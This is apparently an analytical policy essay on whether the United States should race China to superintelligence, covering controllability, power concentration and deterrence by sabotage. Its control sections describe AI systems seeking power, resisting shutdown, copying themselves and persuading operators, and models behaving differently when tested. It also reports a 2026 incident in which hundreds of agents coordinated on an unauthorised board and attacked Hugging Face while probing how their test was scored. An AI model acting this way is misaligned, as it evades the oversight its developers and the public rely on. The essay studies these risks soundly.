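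Governments have some control over how vulnerable their nuclear forces are. A government that fears a rival's AI lead can buy decoys, protect its command networks and vary its patrols years in advance, without having superintelligence. These measures would reduce the harm to the United States of coming second, whatever China did. People who make the race argument rarely mention this option, although it is much cheaper than competing for world supremacy and would be worth having even if the United States won.

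Americans fear that China would use a decisive advantage ruthlessly, and hope that the United States could use one to keep the peace. If the American government were unwilling to coerce anyone, winning would mainly protect the country, and a sturdier deterrent could provide some of that protection. A government willing to coerce others would gain far more, but China would then have good reason to treat an American victory as intolerable. On present evidence, a lead of less than a year would probably not let either country dominate the other, unless an intelligence explosion turned out to be extremely fast and nuclear forces much easier to disable than Fearon thinks. That uncertainty is large enough to justify serious preparation, but it does not support Bessent's claim that nothing would matter if China won.

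## Would the country that built it first be able to control it?

A government could use superintelligence against its rivals only if the superintelligence followed orders. If the system pursued other goals, the winning country would be in as much danger as the losing one. Some critics of the race therefore think that winning it would bring nothing worth having. The strict form of this empty-prize claim is that nobody can control a superintelligence built by present methods, so it makes no difference whether Americans or Chinese build it.

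Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if any company or country builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, including the builders. Yudkowsky had already written in Time magazine in March 2023 that anyone who talked of arms races was a fool, because humanity would live or die together.

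The clearest statement about China comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. His *The Hopium Wars* (2024) argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that both sides in a "suicide race" lose massively if either one finishes. That November he told a conference in Lisbon, "It's a suicide race where whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control", according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, he called the idea that AGI would give its creator power a "false hope". Tegmark's claim goes further than the strict form of the argument, because it covers AGI that only matches the most competent people. He quotes an older version of the idea from Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that "at some stage" we should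 expect them to take control.

People sometimes confuse the strict form with two weaker claims. The first is that the prize would not last because rivals would catch up, which is the point of Gwern's question about what the winner would do next. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, since it could not keep one on nuclear weapons. The second is that the prize would go to the few people who command the system rather than to their country. Both claims assume that somebody controls the system, so they would still need an answer if researchers solved the alignment problem, but would hardly matter if nobody could solve it. Bayesian Investor's *Beating China to ASI* (2025) keeps the questions separate by setting aside the possibility that AI kills everyone, then examining who would benefit from an American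 victory.

### The strict argument

Written out, the strict form has five premises:

1. Developers using methods like today's will reach superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it.
2. These methods do not let developers choose what a system will pursue.
3. A superintelligence with unintended goals would seek power and resist correction.
4. People could not stop it.
5. All this is equally true of every developer.

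In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that the world is closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and that companies spend far less on control than on capabilities. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. If a company claimed to have a secret one, he would call that a lie, because a company with a plan would have reason to share it, since even the losers of the race would be better off if the winner kept control. But a company might hide its control methods for profit, because methods that make a model obedient also make it a better product. Still, Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence, which supports Tegmark's main point. Nobody knows whether there will be a plan by the time superintelligence arrives.

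**Unintended goals.** Rendall and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong. Developers may specify the wrong objective, and the system may then pursue it even if it recognises what they meant. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers reward results that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers may also reward the right behaviour without knowing why the system behaves that way. Many different goals could lead a system to behave well in training but very differently elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having surviving children and produced people who use contraception.

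This premise is well supported if it means only that developers cannot choose a system's goals precisely. But the same training methods have produced models that follow instructions most of the time, so training clearly has a lot of influence. The strict argument holds only if the remaining error is fatal. Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out the right values for itself. Rendall and colleagues answer that even if it did, it might not choose to act on them.

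Power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so an AI system could seek them without hating anyone. Stephen Hawking compared people to ants whose anthill stands where someone wants to build a hydroelectric project. The usefulness of power is a reason to expect some pull towards it, but we can't infer from this how strong the pull would be or whether training could overcome it. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI could still fail to get much power.

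A country could try to switch off a dangerous superintelligence, but the superintelligence would have a reason to prevent this, since it could achieve almost nothing while switched off. It could copy itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, imagines it sending its source code to weak foreign governments with a promise of world domination. Persuasion is the least speculative of these methods. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-argued debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers did. However, persuading a trained operator to ignore an alarm is much harder than persuading someone to give to charity.

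Supporters of the race cannot easily reject this premise. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race argument assumes superintelligence can overwhelm a superpower's armed forces. A system that could do that to China could presumably do it to the United States. Someone who doubts, as James Fearon does, that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power can more easily believe that people would keep some means of resistance. But hidden submarines would be of little use against a system that already ran the country's own networks. Doubts about a decisive advantage also weaken the reason to race.

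The last premise is that the problem of control is the same for everyone. American and Chinese companies use similar methods, so if those methods cannot produce a controllable superintelligence, it hardly matters who uses them. But if control is merely difficult, a skilled and patient developer has a better chance than a reckless one, so it matters who builds it. The premise therefore holds only if the others are close to certain.

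Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, would be about 59 percent sure that all five are true. That is much less certainty than Yudkowsky and Soares claim, but it would still be an enormous risk to take for a geopolitical advantage.

The most common objection to the strict form is that nobody has proved superintelligence uncontrollable. That is true, and Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that every possible approach to alignment must fail before superintelligence arrives. But a government deciding whether to race also needs a reason to believe that it would keep control. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses once were. Tegmark wants developers to provide numerical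 safety guarantees before anyone deploys AGI, similar to those required in other industries. Regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001 percent chance of failure per hour, and a nuclear reactor to have less than a 0.0001 percent chance of a meltdown per year. No developer could give such a guarantee for AGI now. Requiring one would be reasonable even if the strict form is false, although it might delay a system that would have been safe.

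### How racing makes control less likely

Rendall and colleagues hold the more moderate view that control is uncertain and racing makes it less likely. They argue that an unsafe system is quicker and easier to develop than a safe one, so a government whose priority is to finish first will tend to move time, money and staff away from safety. Rivalry also makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on problems both countries need to solve, and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding mistakes.

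The number of developers adds a further danger. If ten laboratories each judge whether the next system is safe to build, the most optimistic one can go ahead even if the other nine refuse. That laboratory is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger, a problem researchers call the unilateralist's curse. A 2020 study found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have paid for today's largest training runs, so cost limits the curse for now.

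Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to show why safety research also depends on being able to stop. The safety range is the range of capability that a developer can handle safely, and the capability frontier is the highest level it has reached. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within that range. When tests show that the frontier is about to leave it, the developer has to slow down until safety research catches up. If competition makes that impossible, the developer can use the tests only to learn that it is in danger.

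Moving fast adds risk even when tests find no problems. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A problem that takes nine months to understand would be manageable if generations came a year apart, but dangerous if they came every six months.

Race supporters can answer that much alignment research needs stronger models. Results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and a strong model could do some of the research itself. OpenAI once planned to build a human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align more powerful systems. If this approach works, a slowdown would delay alignment as well as capabilities, so halving the speed would improve safety less than simple arithmetic implies. This is the best technical argument for moving quickly, but it supports doing so only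 until such a researcher exists, and then waiting while it works. A developer who felt unable to wait would lose most of the benefit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some safety measures, such as laws and agreements between governments, take time however good the models are.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but like Scott Alexander they see a conflict between gaining a decisive lead and keeping control. The winning system would have to be far ahead of every other AI system and every army. That suggests an extremely rapid jump in capabilities, and control methods that worked before the jump might fail after it.

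### What the AI systems of 2026 did

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

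Rendall and colleagues cite these investigations as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident fits the second premise of the strict argument well, since OpenAI had not intended the agents to do this. It fits the third less well, because finding out how a test works is very different from seeking power over people. It also shows that a developer can fail to notice for a week what hundreds of its agents have done. The problem remained in autumn, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

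Testing and monitoring have become less reliable too. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, among other work, for the finding that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Astra also had reduced monitorability, meaning it was harder for people to tell what the model was doing and why. Both problems make it harder to find out whether a later model has dangerous goals, though neither shows that Astra did.

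Some of the evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic. In August 2026 the company published a study of automated alignment research, in which AI models do the work of alignment researchers. It has also rated the risks that its own models pose. Automated research matters most for the race argument because, if it works, a country with a lead in compute could use that compute for safety research shortly before the most dangerous stage, much as Aschenbrenner proposes. But people would have to check research done by systems they do not yet trust, and checking would get harder as the systems became more capable than the people. The risk ratings apply to existing models, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

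Evidence from current systems supports firmer conclusions about today's methods than about superintelligence. If developers cannot fully control current agents, they have not solved the alignment problem. But people did contain the agents of 2026, and researchers could study each failure. Good behaviour is also limited evidence, since a weaker model may obey partly because it would gain nothing by disobeying, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them. The events of 2026 therefore count strongly against confidence that the winner would control its superintelligence, but they do not establish that control is impossible.

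### How much safety is a better chance of winning worth?

An example with invented numbers shows how even an uncertain effect on safety can change the decision. Suppose that somebody will certainly build superintelligence. The United States has a 50 percent chance of being first if it shows restraint and an 80 percent chance if it races. Racing lowers the chance that the winner controls the system from 60 to 40 percent. Count a controlled American victory as 1, loss of control as 0, and a controlled victory by the rival as v. The expected values are:

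racing = 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.2v) = 0.32 + 0.08v

restraint = 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5v) = 0.30 + 0.30v

Racing and restraint are equally good when v, the value of a controlled Chinese victory as a fraction of an American one, is about 0.09. Restraint is better if v is higher. To prefer racing on these numbers, an American would have to think that living under Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as everyone losing control of AI, which could mean extinction.

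The result depends heavily on how much racing damages control, as the next table shows. The other numbers stay the same.

| Chance of control if the United States races | Restraint is better if v is above |
|---|---|
| 0.6 (no damage) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.25 |

The disagreement over racing can depend entirely on how much racing reduces the chance of controlling superintelligence, which nobody has measured. If racing doesn't reduce that chance, anyone who prefers an American victory should race, but if it halves the chance, restraint is better even for someone who considers a Chinese victory somewhat worse than loss of control.

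If the chance of control is zero in every case, as the strict claim holds, then racing and restraint are both worth nothing in the example, because it assumes that somebody builds superintelligence anyway. The claim therefore removes the reason to race, but American restraint would help only if it delayed the first superintelligence or led others to stop as well.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government chooses to build superintelligence. The government believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance exactly as bad as loss of control. Building then carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and waiting a 20 percent risk, so the government builds. But this choice depends on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose that China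 would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. Waiting would then carry a 2 percent risk of loss of control and an 18 percent risk of Chinese dominance. Counting only the possible harms, waiting would be better if Chinese dominance were less than about 44 percent as bad as loss of control.

Some people do consider losing the race about as bad as losing control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in a close race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The Lowy Institute similarly predicts that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* warns that Beijing could win the race and unleash a power it cannot control, but concludes that Beijing has to compete anyway. The physicist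 Arthur Compton took the opposite view when asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

Compton's ranking is easier to defend, because people can outlive a conquest and recover from it. A dictatorship that superintelligence made permanent would be a closer comparison, and someone who thought it both very likely and very cruel could reasonably give v a value near zero. But that belief is much stronger than the ordinary view that American leadership would be better.

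### Would a careful leader be safer?

The example gives the winner the same chance of control whichever country wins. Supporters of the race can object that the United States would be more careful than China, so an American victory would make control more likely. Aschenbrenner writes in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He thinks the greatest danger is a race too close for either side to be cautious.

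The calculation can include this objection. Suppose that China would have only a 30 percent chance of controlling the system whatever the United States did, while the American chances stay at 60 percent with restraint and 40 percent with racing. The threshold for v then rises from 0.09 to about 0.22. If China had no chance of control, racing would be slightly better whatever the value of v, at 0.32 against 0.30. The objection is therefore strong if the rival is extremely careless. It would be stronger still if a longer lead let the United States keep its chance of control at 60 percent while racing, because racing would then not make an American win any less safe.

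Controlling superintelligence would require the country that built it first to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would. They note that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of global AI dominance but shown little concern for alignment. In early 2025 the administration set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who included most of the government's AI staff. Companies have a mixed record on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superintelligence alignment team, but disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise. The pauses of 2026 show that American laboratories will sometimes stop dangerous work, but those pauses came after serious incidents and lasted only weeks.

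China could make the same argument about American carelessness. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, illustrated the problem with this reasoning in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Time, May 2023). She imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he would do it more carefully than his neighbour. Even if he is right about the neighbour, he may still break the ice.

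A careful country can also make its rival safer without beating it. According to Rendall and colleagues, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish what it learns about alignment. This would help most with methods that take little time or money to use, since a rival in a hurry might ignore one that delayed it by months. Some methods might also make the rival's models more capable. Even so, publishing alignment research could help a country that worries about Chinese carelessness to reduce that risk.

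### Gains on the way

Systems short of superintelligence already bring real benefits, so a country that gave up the whole field would lose a lot. This is a strong objection to calling all AI competition pointless, but the strict form of the argument does not require that claim. In *The Hopium Wars* Tegmark recommends going "full steam ahead" with "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He expects it to improve medicine, road safety, energy and education, and notes that military AI also counts as tool AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. He thinks AGI would add too little to justify the risk, and would be worth waiting a couple of decades for.

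A government could accept the empty-prize claim and still compete hard in these areas. It would have a reason to stop where control became doubtful, but that point is hard to find. Tegmark's definition doesn't help much, because it makes AI a tool only if people can control it, and developers need to find out whether they can. A general model that writes software or designs experiments may be both a useful product and a step towards superintelligence. It could stay under control while helping someone build a successor that did not.

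Tegmark wants regulators to require proof of safety, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and to apply the rule to developing AGI as well as selling it. The principle is good but hard to apply. Engineers can run thousands of engines until some fail, but nobody can safely measure how often a superintelligence would escape by letting it happen. A regulator would have to use evidence from weaker systems to stop development at some level short of superintelligence, and accept that the limit might be too strict. The country would lose some growth and perhaps some medical discoveries, but it would keep most of what people now use AI for.

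### Who would control it?

Even if developers solved the alignment problem, their country might not get the prize. A system powerful enough to defeat every foreign government would give whoever commanded it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a company, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment could be in command. Any of them could carry out a coup much more easily, since they would not need soldiers who might refuse.

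Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, so that it can refuse orders. A system that refused unlawful orders would be partly outside its operators' control, but one that obeyed every order would be the ideal weapon for a coup. If it refused an order from the president, officials would have to decide whether it was protecting the constitution or malfunctioning. Engineers would need help from lawyers, legislators and public debate to settle in advance what it should do, and a project run quickly and in secret would leave little room for that.

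Nuclear weapons are the closest American precedent, but they offer limited reassurance. The president alone can order their use, yet no president has been able to rule by threatening Americans with them. Nuclear weapons can't help a president arrest opponents or collect taxes, but superintelligence could. Katzke and Futerman suspect that democratic institutions could not restrain such power, and that the best outcome left would be enlightened despotism. They may be too pessimistic, since a legislature that acted early could divide authority over the system among several institutions. But a race gives the legislature less time to act and more reason to put off anything that might slow the project.

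The chance of a dictatorship at home also changes the worked example, which gives every controlled American victory a value of 1. If it halved that value, the threshold for v would also halve, to about 0.045.

People could also lose control without a coup. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a gradual takeover in which every AI system does what its users ask. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, and governments do the same because they fear falling behind. Each step is voluntary, but people end up with little influence over how their society runs. Better alignment would not prevent this, because the systems already obey their users and the pressure to delegate comes from competition. A country that had won one race by delegating as much as possible to AI would find it hard to take those decisions back.

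## Would a rival power let another country finish?

A country trying to build superintelligence would need months or years to finish, and its rivals would probably notice. A rival that expected the finished system to leave it defenceless would have a strong reason to stop the project first. American politicians say very little about how China might respond to a faster American project, although they talk a great deal about what China might build if the United States slowed down.

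### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that supporters of the race already make. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are reasonably rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. There is much less to win if the first assumption is false, and China would have no motive to race without the second. Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if both were true, without defending either.

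The advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence to be decisive. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentive for a nuclear first strike by giving priority to weapons that could survive one. A superintelligence that could find and disable those weapons would bring the incentive back. China and Russia would then have as much reason to fear an American project as Americans have to fear a Chinese one. They could learn of the danger from public sources, since Dario Amodei has written of using AI to achieve an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

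The threatened government would have to act before the leader gained its decisive advantage, because resistance would be useless afterwards. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but Katzke and Futerman think a government might risk a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and bet that the United States would not answer with full-scale nuclear war. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but that promise does not cover cyberweapons or conventional missiles.

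They also cite a war game about AI development in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players don't risk real cities, so the result is better evidence that an attack can look logical than that real leaders would order one.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a country could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and the country has no reason to hurry.
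- It hides the project. But rivals could monitor its electricity use, construction, chip purchases and researchers.
- Its main rival expects to have a good chance of winning. But this requires a very close race, in which neither side can spare time for safety.

If spies can steal the model, the rival keeps up and the leader gains little by racing. Better security could prevent the theft, but it would give the rival more reason to attack by removing its peaceful way of keeping up. Moving the project to a few heavily guarded sites would also make an attack easier, because there would be fewer targets to hit.

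Supporters of the race therefore face a dilemma. The more decisive the advantage would be, the more reason China has to attack before the United States gets it. If the advantage would be modest, war is unlikely, but the United States also loses less by coming second.

The dilemma has two gaps. Chinese companies could approach superintelligence while their government still saw AI mainly as industrial policy, so the United States could face a competitor whose leaders saw no reason to attack. And a government could understand the threat but decide that American retaliation was the greater danger. Katzke and Futerman say only that a rival might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. They disagree with people who expect deterrence to hold mainly about how likely this is.

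### The security dilemma

Two countries can come close to war without either wanting to dominate the other. In a security dilemma, the steps one country takes to protect itself make another less secure. The second country responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to be afraid. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

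A superintelligence project could meet both of Jervis's conditions. If the system could disarm a nuclear power, attacking would be easier than defending. The United States could use the same data centre to design medicines, missile defences or a disarming attack, so Beijing would learn little about American intentions from satellite photographs of it.

The United States could promise not to use its advantage against China, but nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests a way to make it more believable. American developers could instruct their AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. Delaney expects the United States to resist this constraint. China would also need to verify that the system contained the rule and would follow it, which even its developers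 cannot yet be sure of.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to interfere with any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, and they want to build a system of deterrence on that expectation. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Under MAIM, no state bids for dominance because each knows that its rivals would sabotage the attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world may end up with such a system by default. States would have reason to sabotage a rival's project because they would fear that the rival would dominate them or lose control of its AI.

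The interference would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage to find out how close the rival was, then turn to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or cutting a data centre's cables. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then fire missiles at data centres, then threaten targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's list of possible steps includes killing leading researchers. The most extreme step is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could wreck electronics across the continental United States.

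For this to be stable, each side would have to know roughly what would provoke the other and how the other would respond. Otherwise, one side might mistake a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose as their clearest red line an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help. They also want inspections, so that governments don't attack because of faulty information.

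AI projects would also have to remain vulnerable. A country that moved its data centres deep underground would appear to be preparing to break out. Delaney says supporters of this system could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and could forgo the strongest computer security. Weak security would be a serious drawback, because it also helps thieves and criminals. It also conflicts with Anthropic's plan to lengthen the American lead partly by protecting its models from Chinese copying.

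If deterrence by sabotage works, no country can win the race alone, and an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would mostly invite attacks. If it does not work, the United States might be able to finish but could still have to fight a rival that tried to stop it.

### Would the threats be believed?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They think four are missing for AI and the other three are doubtful.

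| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack crosses a clear line | Missing: AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| The victim can see the attack coming | Missing: a state might hide a project, or outsiders might misjudge its power |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing: AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Doubtful: nobody knows what AI-enabled attacks could disable |
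| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Doubtful: developers can rebuild data centres or move the work |
| The weapons stay under human control | Doubtful: an AI system might not |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Missing so far |

Judging a rival's progress would be especially hard because a laboratory whose AI had started to improve itself would leave no trace in the air, as a nuclear test does. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even with that evidence, some senior officials in Washington at first refused to believe that the American monopoly was over, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

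Fear of retaliation could also deter the saboteur. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now. If American leaders expected this, they would ignore the threat of sabotage.

David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He lists seven conditions for deterrence. The forbidden act must be impossible without crossing a red line. The side making the threat must be able to monitor that line, must have communicated it clearly, and must be both able and willing to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must exceed the expected gain, and the threatened government must care about such harm.

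Abecassis finds the conditions about red lines the hardest to meet. If a government waits to act until AI systems are doing all the research, it may have too little time. An earlier line is hard to define because a better programming model is also a better AI researcher. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would help governments demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

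He also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, because developers can go back to earlier copies of a model after an attack. Even the Stuxnet virus probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. The threat of a delay is unlikely to deter a government that hopes for world dominance, so the rival would have to threaten wider punishment, which makes war more likely. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a government has little to lose by ignoring the threat, because it would be about as badly off halting its project as having it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote this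 objection and reply to it along with the others.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the nuclear comparison misleading. A state that sabotages a project is trying to stop it from succeeding, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme. This doesn't depend on retaliating after an attack, and the sabotage works even if nobody knows who carried it out. They think an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. A red line also doesn't have to be exact. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down its power grid. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money and time protecting itself.

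These replies answer the objection about attribution well. They are less convincing about whether a threat would stop a government that believed its survival depended on winning. Hendrycks and Khoja's best point is that the danger of war comes from the race. Even if sabotage is a poor deterrent, frightened governments may try it, and may turn to missiles if it fails.

Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that deterrence by sabotage would work roughly as described (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but readers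 can use them to see how much each step affects the result.

### What leaders would have to believe

Leaders who doubt that superintelligence is possible, or that it would be decisive, will neither fear a rival's project nor attack it. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says that what leaders believe about AI matters more for peace than how fast it actually progresses. Many of the Chinese government's advisers already doubt that current methods will be enough. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. They would then have less reason to fear American domination but more reason to fear an accident.

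In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude from three scenarios that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. Much of what we know about nuclear deterrence supports this conclusion. The attacker would risk its own cities to stop a danger that might never arrive, and the attack might only delay it. It could instead, for example, steal the model or make its own nuclear forces harder to find. James Fearon argues that a well-prepared nuclear power could survive a rival's superintelligence. If he is right, such a power has less reason to start a war, as well as less reason to race.

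But a government could start a war because it believed its rival was about to become capable of a disarming attack, even if such an attack was technically impossible. Chinese officials can read Scott Bessent's warnings to Americans about a Chinese victory and apply the same reasoning to an American one. Their beliefs could also change late in the race, when they would have little time to look for a peaceful response.

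Burdette and Demelash find a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than a war to prevent a monopoly. In a war to preserve it, the country that had won the race would attack to keep the others from catching up. Gwern Branwen's question about what the United States would do with its lead is partly about this kind of war. American voters who accept the race as a way to stay safe may not realise that victory could bring pressure to attack China.

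Sarah Kreps's own chapter gives race supporters some help. She thinks that the most dangerous time is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, and that a faster, more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed is dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, and countries seeking a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to keep their progress secret.

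### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. The attack on Iraq led Saddam Hussein to start a larger secret programme, and outsiders discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

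Governments have been much more careful when the target could do severe damage in return. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and the United States negotiated instead. In 1969, during border fighting with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had a tiny arsenal, yet the Soviet Union did not attack.

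China and the United States now have far larger arsenals than China had in 1969, so the record supports Burdette and Demelash. But the record may understate the danger. The Soviet Union could tolerate a Chinese bomb because its own weapons would still deter an attack. A government that expected superintelligence to make its weapons useless would have more reason to gamble on an attack.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American AI project, because it has a large nuclear arsenal but little chance of keeping up in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that such a country might even prefer war if it could neither disrupt the leader nor steal its models. People who discuss only how China would respond to an American race leave out this risk.

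### Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and most of its best factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would defend the island, but a Chinese attack could easily lead to war between the United States and China.

The race could make such an attack more attractive. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off much of the American supply of new chips without an attack on American soil. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that a powerful state could block the supply chain for months or years. China would suffer too, but American export controls have already denied it many of the best chips TSMC makes, so it would lose less. Chips already in American data centres would keep running, so a blockade would do the most damage if it began years before superintelligence. A Chinese government that planned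 to use one would therefore have to move early.

China has strong reasons not to attack Taiwan. It could not count on running captured chip factories, which need foreign machines, materials and engineers, and a war would badly damage its own economy. The AI race is probably a weaker motive than the dispute over who should govern the island. But China already wants Taiwan, and it might see American progress in AI as a reason not to wait.

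A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI projects, even if it started for reasons unrelated to AI. Mueller warns that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, and Delaney thinks that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork heavy-water plant because the Allies feared a German atomic bomb. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so they did not have to decide whether the raid was worth starting a war.

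### How much should a small chance of nuclear war count?

Delaney's guesses also imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would seriously damage American AI development and the United States would refuse to back down, though he does not make this calculation. Only some of these confrontations would lead to nuclear war. If one in ten did, the chance of nuclear war would be just under 2 percent.

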